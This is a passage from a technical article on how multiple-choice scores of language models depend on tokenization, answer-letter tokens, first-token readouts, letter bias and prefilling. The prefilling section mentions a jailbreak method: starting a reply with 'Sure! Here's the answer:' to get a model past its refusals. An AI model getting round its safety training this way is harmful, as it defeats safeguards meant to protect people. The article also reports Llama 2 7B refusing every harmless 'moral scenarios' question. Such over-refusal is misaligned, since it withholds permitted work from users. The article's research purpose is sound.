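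$$-\log_2 p(y^* \mid x) = \underbrace{-\log_2 P(F \mid x)}_{\text{format}} + \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 P(Y = c^* \mid F, x)\right)}_{\text{decision}} + \underbrace{\left(-\log_2 P(y^* \mid Y = c^*, F, x)\right)}_{\text{rendering}}$$

In the breathing mask example, the model gave the four letters probabilities of 0.45 (the correct " B"), 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.75 in total. Suppose a second model, with a different tokenizer, puts more probability on line breaks and other tokens, so that each letter gets half as much.

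| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of " B" | 0.45 | 0.225 |
| Total for all four letters | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Format term (bits) | 0.42 | 1.42 |
| Decision term (bits) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Total cost of " B" (bits) | 1.15 | 2.15 |
| Bits per byte (two bytes) | 0.58 | 1.08 |

Both models choose B, and both give it a probability of 60% once the probabilities of the four letters are rescaled to sum to one. But the second model's bits per byte is nearly twice as high. Accuracy and the decision term depend only on the rescaled probabilities, so halving the probability of every option changes neither.

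This is exact for the plain sum of log-probabilities but not for length-normalized scores. Halving every option's probability subtracts the same amount from each log-probability, but dividing by length then shrinks that amount more for long answers than for short ones. A change in the format term can therefore change which option has the highest length-normalized score.

The rendering term is zero in these multiple-choice tests because each option is a single fixed string. It can be very large when the model writes its own answer. Suppose a model reaches the right number on a GSM8K problem half the time, but gives the exact wording of the reference solution a probability of 2⁻⁶⁰. Of those 60 bits of surprisal, one comes from whether the answer is right, and the other 59 come from writing that particular solution instead of another correct one. Nobody can compute this split exactly for real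 problems, because there are too many correct solutions to sum their probabilities.

The split is easy to compute for multiple-choice questions. Schaeffer and Koyejo computed it for 49 models with 14 tokenizers from TokSuite and 24 from TokEval, on four benchmarks, with both option-letter and answer-text scoring. For each of the sixteen combinations of suite, benchmark and scoring method, they fitted a line whose slope is the average change in the decision term when a change of tokenizer raises bits per byte by one. A slope of 0.08 means that if one tokenizer is 0.10 bits per byte worse than another, only about 0.008 of that difference is in the decision term, and the rest is in the format term.

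| Benchmark | Scoring | TokSuite | TokEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Option letter | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| MMLU | Answer text | 0.33 | 0.08 |
| ARC-Easy | Option letter | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer text | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| HellaSwag | Option letter | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| HellaSwag | Answer text | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| GPQA | Option letter | −0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPQA | Answer text | 0.19 | 0.25 |

Every slope is below one half, so the format term accounts for most of the difference in all sixteen conditions. The eight option-letter conditions are weak evidence because all the models were guessing on option letters. Guessing among four options makes the decision term about two bits with any tokenizer, so it could not vary much. The answer-text conditions are more informative, and their slopes range from 0.03 to 0.46.

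The 95% interval extends above one half only on HellaSwag with answer-text scoring. HellaSwag's wrong endings are machine-written, so a model that is better at predicting human writing will favour the right ending even if it ignores the passage. When Schaeffer and Koyejo removed the passage, TokEval's models still chose correctly 31% of the time, compared with 36% with the passage, and the slope was almost as steep as before.

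The decision term also tracks accuracy better than the full cost does on two of three benchmarks. Across TokEval's tokenizers on ARC-Easy answer text, its rank correlation with accuracy is −0.89, compared with −0.37 for the full cost. On HellaSwag the figures are −0.94 and −0.81, and on MMLU they are almost equal (−0.43 and −0.47). Bits per byte on the correct answers can evidently be a good guide to accuracy on some benchmarks, but HellaSwag is the benchmark where this is the weakest evidence of understanding the question.

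Schaeffer and Koyejo's analysis contains a small tokenization artifact. They tokenize each prompt and answer together, while the evaluation harness tokenizes them separately. The two methods can produce different tokens with the BLOOM and TokenMonster tokenizers. With separate tokenization, TokSuite's slope on MMLU answer text falls from 0.33 to 0.19.

### Why compression tracks scores across released models

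*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), an influential earlier study, found a much closer link between bits per character and benchmark scores. It tested 31 released base models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. It measured bits per character on recent web pages, GitHub code and mathematics papers, chosen to postdate the models' training data as far as possible. In each area, the average benchmark score fell almost linearly as bits per character rose, with a correlation of about −0.95. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether the relationship is linear for code, which has a much stricter syntax than ordinary language.

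The two findings are compatible because the released models differ from each other far more than the models in the training experiments do. The released models range from 1.3 to 72 billion parameters and come from many developers. Larger or better-trained models compress text better and answer more questions correctly, so the two measures are correlated. Huang and colleagues also excluded poorly trained models, whose scores are mostly noise.

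The correlation between bits per character and accuracy depends on how widely the models' bits per character vary, as an invented example shows. Suppose accuracy rises by one point for every 0.01 fall in bits per character, and other influences scatter the scores with a standard deviation of two points. If the models are spread evenly over 0.30 bits per character, accuracy changes by 30 points across the set, far more than the scatter, and the correlation is about −0.97. If they are spread evenly over only 0.01 bits per character, accuracy changes by one point and the correlation is about −0.14, even though the underlying relationship is the same.

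Range is probably only part of the explanation. More parameters and data presumably help a model choose the right answer as well as predict its wording, whereas changing the tokenizer mostly affects the format term. A correlation of −0.95 across released models is good evidence that compression can be used to distinguish weak models from strong ones, but it is little help in choosing between two tokenizers for the same network.

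### OpenAI's falling loss

This question became relevant to AI policy in November 2026, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that developers compare their models by perplexity and use the figures to inform shared safety standards. The post, by OpenAI's chief scientist, includes the company's own measurements. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, analysed them two days later in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). According to the analysis, the data cover 13 base models released since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

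Log-perplexity usually means loss per token, though it can also mean loss per byte. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes the data as next-token prediction on held-out code, which suggests a loss per token. The unit matters if the tokenizer changed between models. OpenAI has changed its tokenizers over time, going from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o.

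If the loss is measured per token, switching to longer tokens would hide some of the progress, and switching to shorter ones would exaggerate it. Suppose the loss is 0.50 nats per token, and a new tokenizer splits the same code into 10% more tokens without changing the total loss. The loss per token drops to about 0.45. That drop is more than a quarter of the recent yearly fall, although the model predicts the code no better.

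The effect should be much smaller if the loss is measured per byte. TokEval compares many small models with different tokenizers, and all but one have a loss between roughly 0.71 and 0.75 bits per byte on held-out text.

In both cases a new tokenizer would shift the figures once, while real progress would continue from one model to the next. A single shift could still change the slope of the line fitted to the period after February 2026, because that period is less than a year long. A steady decline across several models with the same tokenizer would rule this out. Comparing developers, as Pachocki proposes, would require loss per byte or total loss on the same text, since their tokenizers differ.

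Pretraining loss also leaves out gains from later training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated this gain for open-weight reasoning models, using an index that combines many benchmarks. Among models whose base versions have equal perplexity, the index rises 52% as fast as it does for the best open-weight models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The estimate was similar whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code, web pages or other training text. If the result also holds for the leading closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity might slow progress by only about half.

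## Experiments that change only the answer token

Training a separate model for each tokenizer takes a lot of compute, and the results still reflect several causes at once. A tester can study a narrower cause with much less compute by keeping the model and the questions fixed and changing only the token that counts as the answer. *Mind the Gap* compares two ways of handling the space before the answer letter. The space either ends the prompt, so the tester reads the probability of the bare letter ("D"), or is part of the answer token, so the tester reads the probability of the spaced letter (" D").

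Only the bare-letter prompt ends in a lone space token, which is a mild case of the prompt-boundary problem. The effect may therefore come partly from this unusual ending and partly from the letter token, and the experiment can't separate the two.

### Fifteen models with and without the space

The study covers 15 open-weight models with 2.7 to 72 billion parameters. On the 14,042 questions of MMLU, every model scored higher with the spaced letter, by about one percentage point on average. The table shows six of the models.

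| Model | Accuracy, "D" | Accuracy, " D" | Calibration error, "D" | Calibration error, " D" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 82.31 | 82.60 | 3.91 | 4.87 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.93 | 83.24 | 1.10 | 0.72 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.47 | 63.93 | 2.58 | 0.50 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 60.17 | 60.28 | 1.40 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.25 | 57.95 | 7.40 | 1.74 |
| GPT Neo 2.7B | 23.65 | 24.39 | 12.00 | 4.05 |

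The accuracy gain is statistically significant for 13 of the 15 models, all except Mistral 7B and Gemma 3 12B. The study uses McNemar's test, which counts only the questions that exactly one readout gets right and checks whether the spaced letter is correct on more of them than chance would predict. A small gain can be significant if the readouts rarely disagree. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct's gain is significant even though it is only 41 questions.

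The choice of token also changes which model leads. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct leads by 53 questions with the bare letter, while Qwen 2.5 72B leads by 90 with the spaced letter. Further down, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B swap places, and the other 11 models keep their ranks. Both swaps are between models that are nearly tied, and people often consult a leaderboard to choose between such models.

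On the five other datasets (ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, HellaSwag, OpenBookQA and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions), the spaced letter scored higher in 74 of 75 comparisons and tied in one. About half of these gains are significant. The largest is 11.7 points, for Qwen 2.5 72B. The paper's text attributes this gain to HellaSwag, but its full table lists it under TruthfulQA (63.3 to 75.0), which has only 817 questions. On HellaSwag, the same model gained 1.3 points, and the largest gain was 9.6 points, for Gemma 3 4B.

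Calibration error measures whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. The tester takes the highest of the four rescaled letter probabilities as the model's confidence and sorts the questions into ten bins by confidence. If the answers in one bin have an average confidence of 65% but only 58% are right, the gap is 7 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of questions in each bin. On MMLU, calibration error fell with the spaced letter for 12 models, significantly for ten of them. It rose for Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B, and very slightly for the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 4B, which was badly calibrated with either token, with an error of about 20 points.

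### Numbers, worked reasoning and other prompts

*Mind the Gap* also varies the prompt, but only for Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest MMLU gain of the 15 models. These results show whether the effect persists in a susceptible model, but they don't measure how large it usually is.

| Prompt for Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy, no space in the label token | Accuracy, space in the label token |
|---|---|---|
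| Standard | 61.47 | 63.93 |
| Labels in parentheses | 62.07 | 64.18 |
| Labels 1 to 4 | 62.21 | 62.21 |
| A space before each letter in the list | 61.89 | 63.25 |
| Options before the question | 44.52 | 48.02 |
| Five solved examples | 63.90 | 65.78 |
| Reasoning before the answer | 69.64 | 70.11 |

The result for numbers is identical because the model receives the same tokens and the tester reads the same digit in both conditions. Llama's tokenizer has no token for a space followed by a digit, so it splits " 1" into a space and "1". The identical result checks the method, but it doesn't show that numeric labels are safer in general. A tester who read the first token of " 1" instead of the last would be comparing the same space token for all four answers.

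When the model reasons step by step before answering, the accuracy gain shrinks to 0.47 points and is no longer significant. The reasoning has usually determined the answer by then, so there are fewer close cases in which the token can change it. Calibration error still falls, from 6.36 to 3.75.

Putting a space before each letter in the list of options slightly hurt the spaced answer letter and slightly helped the bare one. The main argument for the bare letter implies the opposite. The usual list contains the token "D", so the model might find it easier to repeat "D" than to produce " D", and changing the list to " D" should then favor the spaced letter.

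### Whether the more accurate token is the right one

*Mind the Gap* recommends using the spaced letter, and ranking models only by that readout, on the grounds that it improves accuracy and calibration. This is reasonable evidence for a model well above chance, since a readout that yields more right answers probably captures more of the model's knowledge. The gain on Llama 3.1 8B also held across five random reorderings of the options.

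But accuracy can also rise without any knowledge of the answers. GPT Neo 2.7B has a statistically significant gain on MMLU even though both of its scores are below the 25% expected from guessing. The right answer is A on only 22.95% of the questions, so each of the other letters is right 25.7% of the time on average. A model that always guesses A with one form of the answer token and spreads its guesses over B, C and D with the other would gain nearly three points. A similar shift may account for part of the gain in stronger models too, since "A" and " A" are separate tokens and a model may favour them to different degrees. The study doesn't report how often the models chose each letter, which would help to settle this.

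Accuracy also can't guide the choice of token when a question has no right answer, as in an opinion poll. A better reason to prefer the spaced letter is that the tokenizer would produce it at that point in the text. This reasoning applies to any question, though in some prompts it supports using the letter without a space.

In a chat, the model's reply starts on a new line after a marker, so a one-letter reply would normally begin with the bare letter token, which has no leading space. *Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the bare and spaced letters in this setting on 240 reading-comprehension questions. Three Qwen3 models chose the same option with either form on 96% to 98% of the questions. The option chosen with the bare letter matched the model's written answer every time the program could extract one. Both this study and *Mind the Gap* include a Qwen3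 model with 8 billion parameters. In *Mind the Gap*, scoring the spaced letter after "Answer:" raised that model's MMLU score by 1.8 points.

This is the closest to a recent replication, and it is small. No study appears to have repeated the full comparison on models released in 2026. The 2025 results support using the natural token after "Answer:", but not adding a space everywhere.

### Adding up the variants of a label

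A tester can read the probabilities of several tokens at the same position instead of choosing one. After "Answer:", a model may assign probability to " B", "B" and " b", which all mean the same option. Researchers combine these variants in different ways.

One way to score an answer that can be written with more than one token is to add the tokens' probabilities. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) sums the probabilities of the spaced and unspaced tokens for each possible rating. It notes that if one option has two variants with a probability of 0.25 each and another has a single variant at 0.40, the sum selects the first option, while a model that always writes its most probable token would produce the second. The sum is correct if the tester wants to know how often each option would appear in randomly sampled replies.

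Others score each answer by its most probable variant, so the highest-scoring answer is the one with the most probable token. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), an interpretability study, uses the larger of the spaced and unspaced probabilities because the natural form has no leading space after an opening quotation mark but usually has one in the middle of a sentence. *RAMP* (2026) applies the same rule to yes-or-no questions about images, taking the highest logit among the single-token spellings of each answer.

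Counting many variants of an answer label can include tokens that are not answers. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) counts every token that matches a label after trimming spaces and ignoring case. For Llama 3.1 8B, this gives seven tokens for A and eight each for B and C. The tokens for A include " a", which is also the English article, whereas " b" and " c" are not common English words. If a model is about to write "a good choice would be", the probability it assigns to " a" is therefore added to A's total.

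Parentheses cause a different problem if the tokenizer splits " (A)" after the opening bracket, because all the options then share a first token and a first-token score can't distinguish them. The opening bracket can go in the prompt instead. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, ended their prompts with "Answer: (" so that the model would put its probability on one form of each letter instead of spreading it over several nearly identical tokens.

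Tokenizers can also split labels badly inside the list of options. *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) tested models that answer questions about images and found lower accuracy for prompt formats in which a label and its punctuation took more than two tokens. The drop was clearest for LLaVA-1.5 and Phi-3.5. The effect was larger for formats in which the label itself took more than one token.

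### Probability outside the options

Some probability always falls on tokens the tester does not read, and rescaling hides how much. In the breathing mask example, B's rescaled probability would still be 0.60 if the four letters had a total probability of 0.00000075 instead of 0.75, and the result would not show that the model was about to write something else.

Guo and colleagues built a case where this happens. In their prompt, they quote a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with A, B, C or D. They then ask for a forecast of how many out of 100 readers would answer correctly after seeing only a short note about the passage. The allowed forecasts are 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and the tester reads the probability of each at the first token of the reply.

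Qwen3-4B answered the quoted question first, with a letter as the most probable token in 118 of 120 cases. The median total probability of the five forecasts was about 10⁻¹⁵, but rescaling still turned these probabilities into a normal-looking forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an average AUC of 0.49. The AUC is the chance that a case the reader answered correctly gets a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong, so random guessing would score 0.5. When Guo and colleagues started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. Deleting the quoted question's instruction also stopped all three models from starting with a letter.

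A low total doesn't always make the score useless. The same study examined lm-polygraph, a library that estimates a model's confidence by asking it whether its own answer is true. On TriviaQA questions, the tokens "True" and "False" had a median combined probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ in the Qwen3 models. The rescaled probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones, with an average AUC of 0.86. A low total is therefore a reason to check what the model writes.

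Researchers handle the missing probability in different ways. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) defines confidence both before and after rescaling. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) excludes conditions from any analysis that needs the full distribution if the probabilities of the valid answers total less than 0.90.

*Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), which uses models to simulate survey answers, fills in missing option probabilities. It requests the 20 most probable tokens and gives each option missing from that list a capped share of the leftover probability. If no option has a usable probability, it assigns them all equal probability. If the model was about to refuse the question, its output could then look like the answers of a population with evenly divided opinions.

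### A preference for the letter or for the place in the list

A model may favour an option because of its letter, regardless of what the option says. Zheng and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors* (2023) by moving every correct answer on MMLU to the same letter. The 30-billion-parameter Llama model scored 53.1% with the answers in their original order, 68.2% when the correct answer was always A, and 41.2% when it was always D.

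This test can't separate a preference for the token "A" from a preference for the first option, because "A" always labels the first option. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) has the same limitation. It found that some models avoid D, but D was always the last option. Zheng and colleagues therefore ran two more tests, one with the letters shuffled (for example, B, D, A, C) and one with the letters removed. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU. The imbalance is the standard deviation, across letters or positions, of how often the model picks the right answer when it has that letter or position.

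| Labels | Imbalance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D in order | 5.5 | 67.2 |
| Shuffled letters | 5.1 | 63.9 |
| No letters | 1.0 | 66.7 |

The imbalance moved with the letters and mostly disappeared when they were removed, so Zheng and colleagues conclude that the main cause is a preference for certain label tokens. The evidence is weaker for other models. Llama 30B and Falcon 40B kept a pronounced imbalance without letters, and for Llama 2 13B and 70B it slightly increased on two of the three benchmarks. Removing the letters also meant that answers had to be measured differently. GPT-3.5 Turbo had to write out the whole option, and for the open models the testers compared length-normalized probabilities of the option texts.

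Nowak, Cadet and Chin varied the labels and the form of the answer separately in *ABCD* (2026). They made 1,000 questions and answers from random words, so any score well above 25% must come from something other than knowledge. They labeled the options with either letters or identical dashes, and asked the 13 models to reply with either a letter or the full text of an option. The prompt included five solved examples, and they moved the correct answers in the examples and the test questions together.

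When letters were used for both the option labels and the answers, no model averaged below 40%, and some exceeded 95%. Replacing the letter labels with dashes helped somewhat. Asking for the full text of the answer helped more, and with both changes eight models averaged about 25%. The form of the answer mattered more than the labels. However, the models wrote out their answers, and much of the effect came from copying the pattern in the examples. When the correct answers were in random order, all the models scored near 25% even with letters. The experiment is a good reason to vary the answers in the examples, but it is weaker evidence about a built-in preference for the token "A".

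For probability scores, Zheng and colleagues proposed a correction called PriDe. It assumes that the probability of a letter is proportional to the model's general preference for that letter times its belief in the option attached to it:

$$P(\text{letter}) \propto P_{\text{prior}}(\text{letter}) \times P_{\text{belief}}(\text{option})$$

Swapping the options makes it possible to separate a model's preference for a letter from its preference for an option. Suppose, as an invented example with two options, that a model prefers A to B by 4 to 1 when option X is under A, and by 1 to 1 when X is under B. Multiplying the two ratios cancels the preference between options and leaves the square of the letter preference, so the model favours the letter A by 2 to 1. Dividing both ratios by this preference gives X a 2 to 1 advantage in either order. PriDe estimates the letter preference by reordering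 the options on a few percent of the questions, then applies the estimate to the rest. Because each letter stays in the same position, the estimate also includes any preference for position.

Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, tested what such a correction repairs, using 41 models and 12 benchmarks. They rotated the options so that each appeared once under every letter. A question on which the model always picks the same option then adds equally to every letter's total, so only questions with changing answers can make the totals uneven. It follows that

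$$\text{unevenness of the letter totals} = \text{share of questions that change} \times \text{unevenness within those questions}$$

where unevenness is the standard deviation of the letters' shares. A model that changes its answer on 20% of four-option questions, always ending up on A, has the same overall unevenness as one that changes on 80% and picks A for 44% of those answers.

Prior correction mostly reduced the second factor, and almost as many answers changed as before. Asking each question with its options in one order and then in reverse, and multiplying each option's two probabilities, removed about a third of the changes. For some of those questions, the model consistently chose the same wrong answer, so fewer changes don't necessarily mean higher accuracy.

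### When models learn to answer by letter

Letter scores also depend on whether the model can connect an answer to its letter. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests this skill separately from knowledge, using questions that contain their own answers, such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four labelled colours. All the models tested could produce the colour itself every time, so any failure came from the lettered format. In checkpoints of the base model Olmo 7B, accuracy jumped from near chance to nearly 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Some checkpoints that passed still did poorly on harder benchmarks.

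Part of the jump occurs because accuracy scores each question as either right or wrong. Soon after the jump, the correct letter's logit was only slightly higher than those of the other letters, and further training widened the gap considerably.

The internal mechanism may also contribute. Lieberum and colleagues studied Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind, and found attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) that attend to the correct option's letter and copy it to the output. These heads are of little use until earlier layers can identify the correct option, and the network can't turn that information into a letter without the heads. Training may therefore do little to strengthen either part until both are in place.

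Lieberum and colleagues suggest that the skill appears only in large models because multiple-choice questions are rare in training text, not because the task is hard. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla scored 26% on MMLU by letter and 32% by answer text, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 68% and 65%. Neither study tested these explanations by training models on more multiple-choice questions.

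Small gaps between the letters' logits may also explain why the space matters more on some datasets than on others. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that the gaps stay small on datasets a model finds difficult, even at the end of training, so a slight shift can change which letter scores highest. In *Mind the Gap*, the average gain from the spaced letter was about 3 points on HellaSwag and TruthfulQA but only 1 point on ARC-Easy, although models that already score 98% on ARC-Easy have little room to improve.

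## Comparisons of the first token with the written answer

Swapping one letter token for another usually changes a score by a point or two. There can be a much larger gap between the letter a model ranks first and the letter it picks in a written reply to the same question. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) was among the first papers to measure how often the two disagree.

They gave six instruction-tuned models each multiple-choice question ten times, with the options in a new order each time. They recorded the option letter with the highest probability at the first token of the reply, then let the model finish writing. A classifier (a language model trained on hand-labelled replies) decided which option the written reply gave. The mismatch rate is the share of cases where the two answers differ. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a sequel by much the same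 group, added Google's Gemma 7B. The table gives the results on MMLU, where the prompt asked for only a single letter.

| Model (instruction-tuned) | Mismatch rate (%) | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8 | 30.2 | 50.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4 | 34.9 | 41.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3 | 40.2 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1 | 51.2 | 52.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2 | 53.9 | 55.6 |
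| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0 | 65.9 | 66.3 |

All seven models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the size of these gaps is weak evidence about current models. Depending on the readout, Gemma 7B scored barely better than guessing or got half the questions right.

Most of the disagreement between the first token and the written answer doesn't show up in accuracy. Llama 2 7B's two answers differed on half of the questions, but their accuracies are only six points apart. A disagreement doesn't affect the gap if both answers are wrong, and disagreements cancel out if each method is right on a different question. This may not matter for a benchmark score, but it should concern anyone who uses the first-token letter to study a particular question.

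Refusals can reverse the gap, making first-token accuracy higher than written accuracy. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject, so its written accuracy there was zero, but its most probable first-token letter was still scored and was sometimes correct. Refusals matter more in opinion polls, where they account for much of the mismatch between first-token and written answers.

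The mismatch also depends on the prompt format. On poll questions, Wang and colleagues found that stricter instructions to answer with a letter lowered it for five of the six models. Showing the model a dummy question that ended in "Answer: C" mostly raised it again. With that template, Llama 2 70B ranked C first about 85% of the time, compared with 32% under the strictest instruction, although its written answers were spread much more evenly. When they changed the dummy answer to "A/B/C", both the first-token ranking and the written answers shifted towards A and B.

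The written answer seems to vary less than the first token when the options change order. *Look at the Text* measured this variation using entropy, which is zero if the answer never changes. For Llama 2 7B, entropy was 1.04 bits with the first token and 0.68 with the written answer. For Mistral 7B v0.2, which nearly always starts its answer with an option letter, it was 0.52 bits with both.

### Why the letters and the text disagree

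An instruction-tuned model has learned to reply in sentences, so its first token is often "The" or "Sure". Let $o$ stand for the possible first tokens of a reply. The probability that the model ends up choosing B is

$$P(\text{chooses B}) = \sum_{o} P(o) \times P(\text{chooses B} \mid o)$$

First-token scoring counts only the terms in which $o$ is itself an option letter. Suppose that, on the breathing mask question, a chat model opens with "The" 95% of the time and chooses B in 80% of those replies (the numbers are invented). It then writes B at least 76% of the time. But at the first position, only 5% of the probability is left for all other tokens. "A" might have 0.006 and "B" 0.003, so the tester would record A, the safety goggles.

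The article "A" can also mislead here, because the first token of a correct reply such as "A breathing mask would keep the spores out" counts towards the wrong option. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025) calls this "misinterpretation" and uses "misalignment" for cases where the most probable first token is not an option letter.

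Sometimes the answer letter comes one or two tokens after the first. Gemma 7B usually began by repeating "Answer:", which made its letter the third token, and the Llama 2 models always began with a space token. *Look at the Text* therefore also tried reading the third token for Gemma and the second for Llama 2. The answers read this way were slightly more robust to changes in the question but still less robust than the written answers, so a fixed offset doesn't explain the whole difference in robustness.

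As with the lm-polygraph scores, a small share of the probability can be very informative. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), which scores its models by first token, argues that the relative probabilities of the letters remain meaningful even when the model would have opened with filler, provided it follows instructions reasonably well. Cappelletti and colleagues' measurements partly support this. With Llama 3.1 8B, the most probable first token was a valid letter on only 9.5% of MMLU questions, yet the most probable letter was the right answer on 63.1%. But Gemma 2 9B scored 33.9% by first token and 72.1% when they supplied the start of its reply. The argument holds for some models and fails badly for others, and a tester can't tell which case applies from the letter scores alone.

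### Newer models and reasoning models

The first token of a current model's reply can vary very little. Kim and No (2026) studied this in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* because they wanted more varied attempts at maths problems during training. They forced a model to begin its solution with each of its 20 most probable first tokens in turn, let it write the rest as usual, and checked the final answer.

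On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Gemma 4 31B gave its most probable first token an average probability of 0.995. The 20th most probable token had a probability of about three in ten million. Solutions that began with the top token were correct 96.66% of the time, and those that began with the 20th were correct 96.63% of the time. The rank of the first token affected accuracy more in the other recent models. Qwen3.6 27B gave its top token a probability of 0.974, and its accuracy fell from 96.4% with that token to 90.1% with the 20th. The base version of Gemma 4 31B spread its probability more widely, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% to 55.3% between the same ranks.

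For the tuned Gemma model, then, the probability of an opening reflects a habit of style and is almost no guide to whether the solution will be right. This finding does not extend to letter probabilities, because a model that has to begin with "B" has already answered, whereas the forced tokens here were words like "First", "Let" and "To", which leave the answer open. A habit of style can still affect letter scoring, because it leaves little probability for other tokens. If a model put as much probability on opening a multiple-choice reply with "The" as Gemma puts on its usual opening, all four letters together would have less than 0.005.

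Whether this happens depends heavily on what the prompt asks for. In the comparison by Guo and colleagues described earlier, the bare letter matched the written answer of three Qwen3 models whenever a program could extract one. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), which studies how models choose a number, measured the probability that the reply starts with a valid bare number. When the models had 30 numbers to choose from, this probability ranged from below 0.0001 to nearly 1 across instruction-tuned models and prompts.

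For reasoning models, a letter score taken before the reasoning measures a first guess. *STEP* (2026) instead cuts the model's written reasoning into steps and reads the scores of the option labels after each step to predict whether the final answer is right. This takes one extra run of the model per step but generates no new text. The method works for any fixed set of answers whose first tokens differ, but only if the tester can see the reasoning and the model's scores.

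### Starting the reply for the model

The simplest fix is prefilling, where the tester writes the beginning of the model's reply and then reads the letter probabilities. The technique comes from attacks on safety training, where starting the reply with "Sure! Here's the answer:" can get a model to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. Cappelletti and colleagues tested the prefill "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is:" on eight instruction-tuned models and 14 benchmarks. The table shows MMLU results for four of the models.

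| Model | Top token is a valid letter (%) | Same, prefilled | Accuracy among letters | Same, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 68.4 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 79.7 |

Every model's average score across the benchmarks rose, from a gain of 1.8 points for Ministral 8B to 25.9 for Gemma 2 9B. Scores fell on some individual benchmarks, and the largest drop was 13.2 points, for Gemma 7B on a set of short moral stories. Calibration mostly improved too.

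Adding "Please answer only with" and the list of options to the prompt was less reliable than prefilling. It raised Gemma 2 9B's MMLU score from 33.9% to 70.2%, nearly as high as prefilling did, but lowered Mistral Nemo's from 65.1% to 58.1%.

Prefilling doesn't always work. Phi-4 still preferred some other token on most MMLU questions. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Mistral 7B Instruct gave valid numbers a total probability below 0.0001 with a prefilled reply, whatever the range. Prefilling worked better for Guo and colleagues, whose forecasting prompt quoted an exam question that models tended to answer instead of giving the forecast. It raised the median probability of the permitted forecasts above 0.5 in all nine models they tried, though only to 0.53 in Falcon 7B. The wording seemed to matter little, since "Number:" worked about as well as a full phrase. A trailing space can matter, because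 on Phi-3 the forecasts had distinct first tokens only when the prefilled text ended in one.

Cappelletti and colleagues compared the repaired score with written answers on three benchmarks and found that it was often at least as accurate. Equal accuracy doesn't mean that the two agree on each question, as the Llama 2 results show. A prefilled model also can't refuse, hedge or work through the problem before answering. The repaired score therefore seems fine for testing a model's knowledge, but much less suitable for predicting the response a user would see.

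### Errors in reading the written answer

Switching to written answers replaces one source of error with another, because a program has to find the answer in the text. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 instruction-tuned models to end their replies with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared the verdicts of a pattern-matching program with those of a large language model, which had agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time on a sample.

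On multiple-choice questions, pattern matching lowered Qwen3 32B's score by 23.8 points and its rank by about 18 places, but did not lower Gemma 3 27B's score. Qwen's loss was larger than the 20.6 points Gemma 7B lost under first-token scoring. Replies in which the program couldn't find an answer accounted for only half a point of Qwen's loss. In the rest, the program found an answer but failed to match it to the reference, probably because it required an exact match, so "B. breathing mask" did not count as "B".

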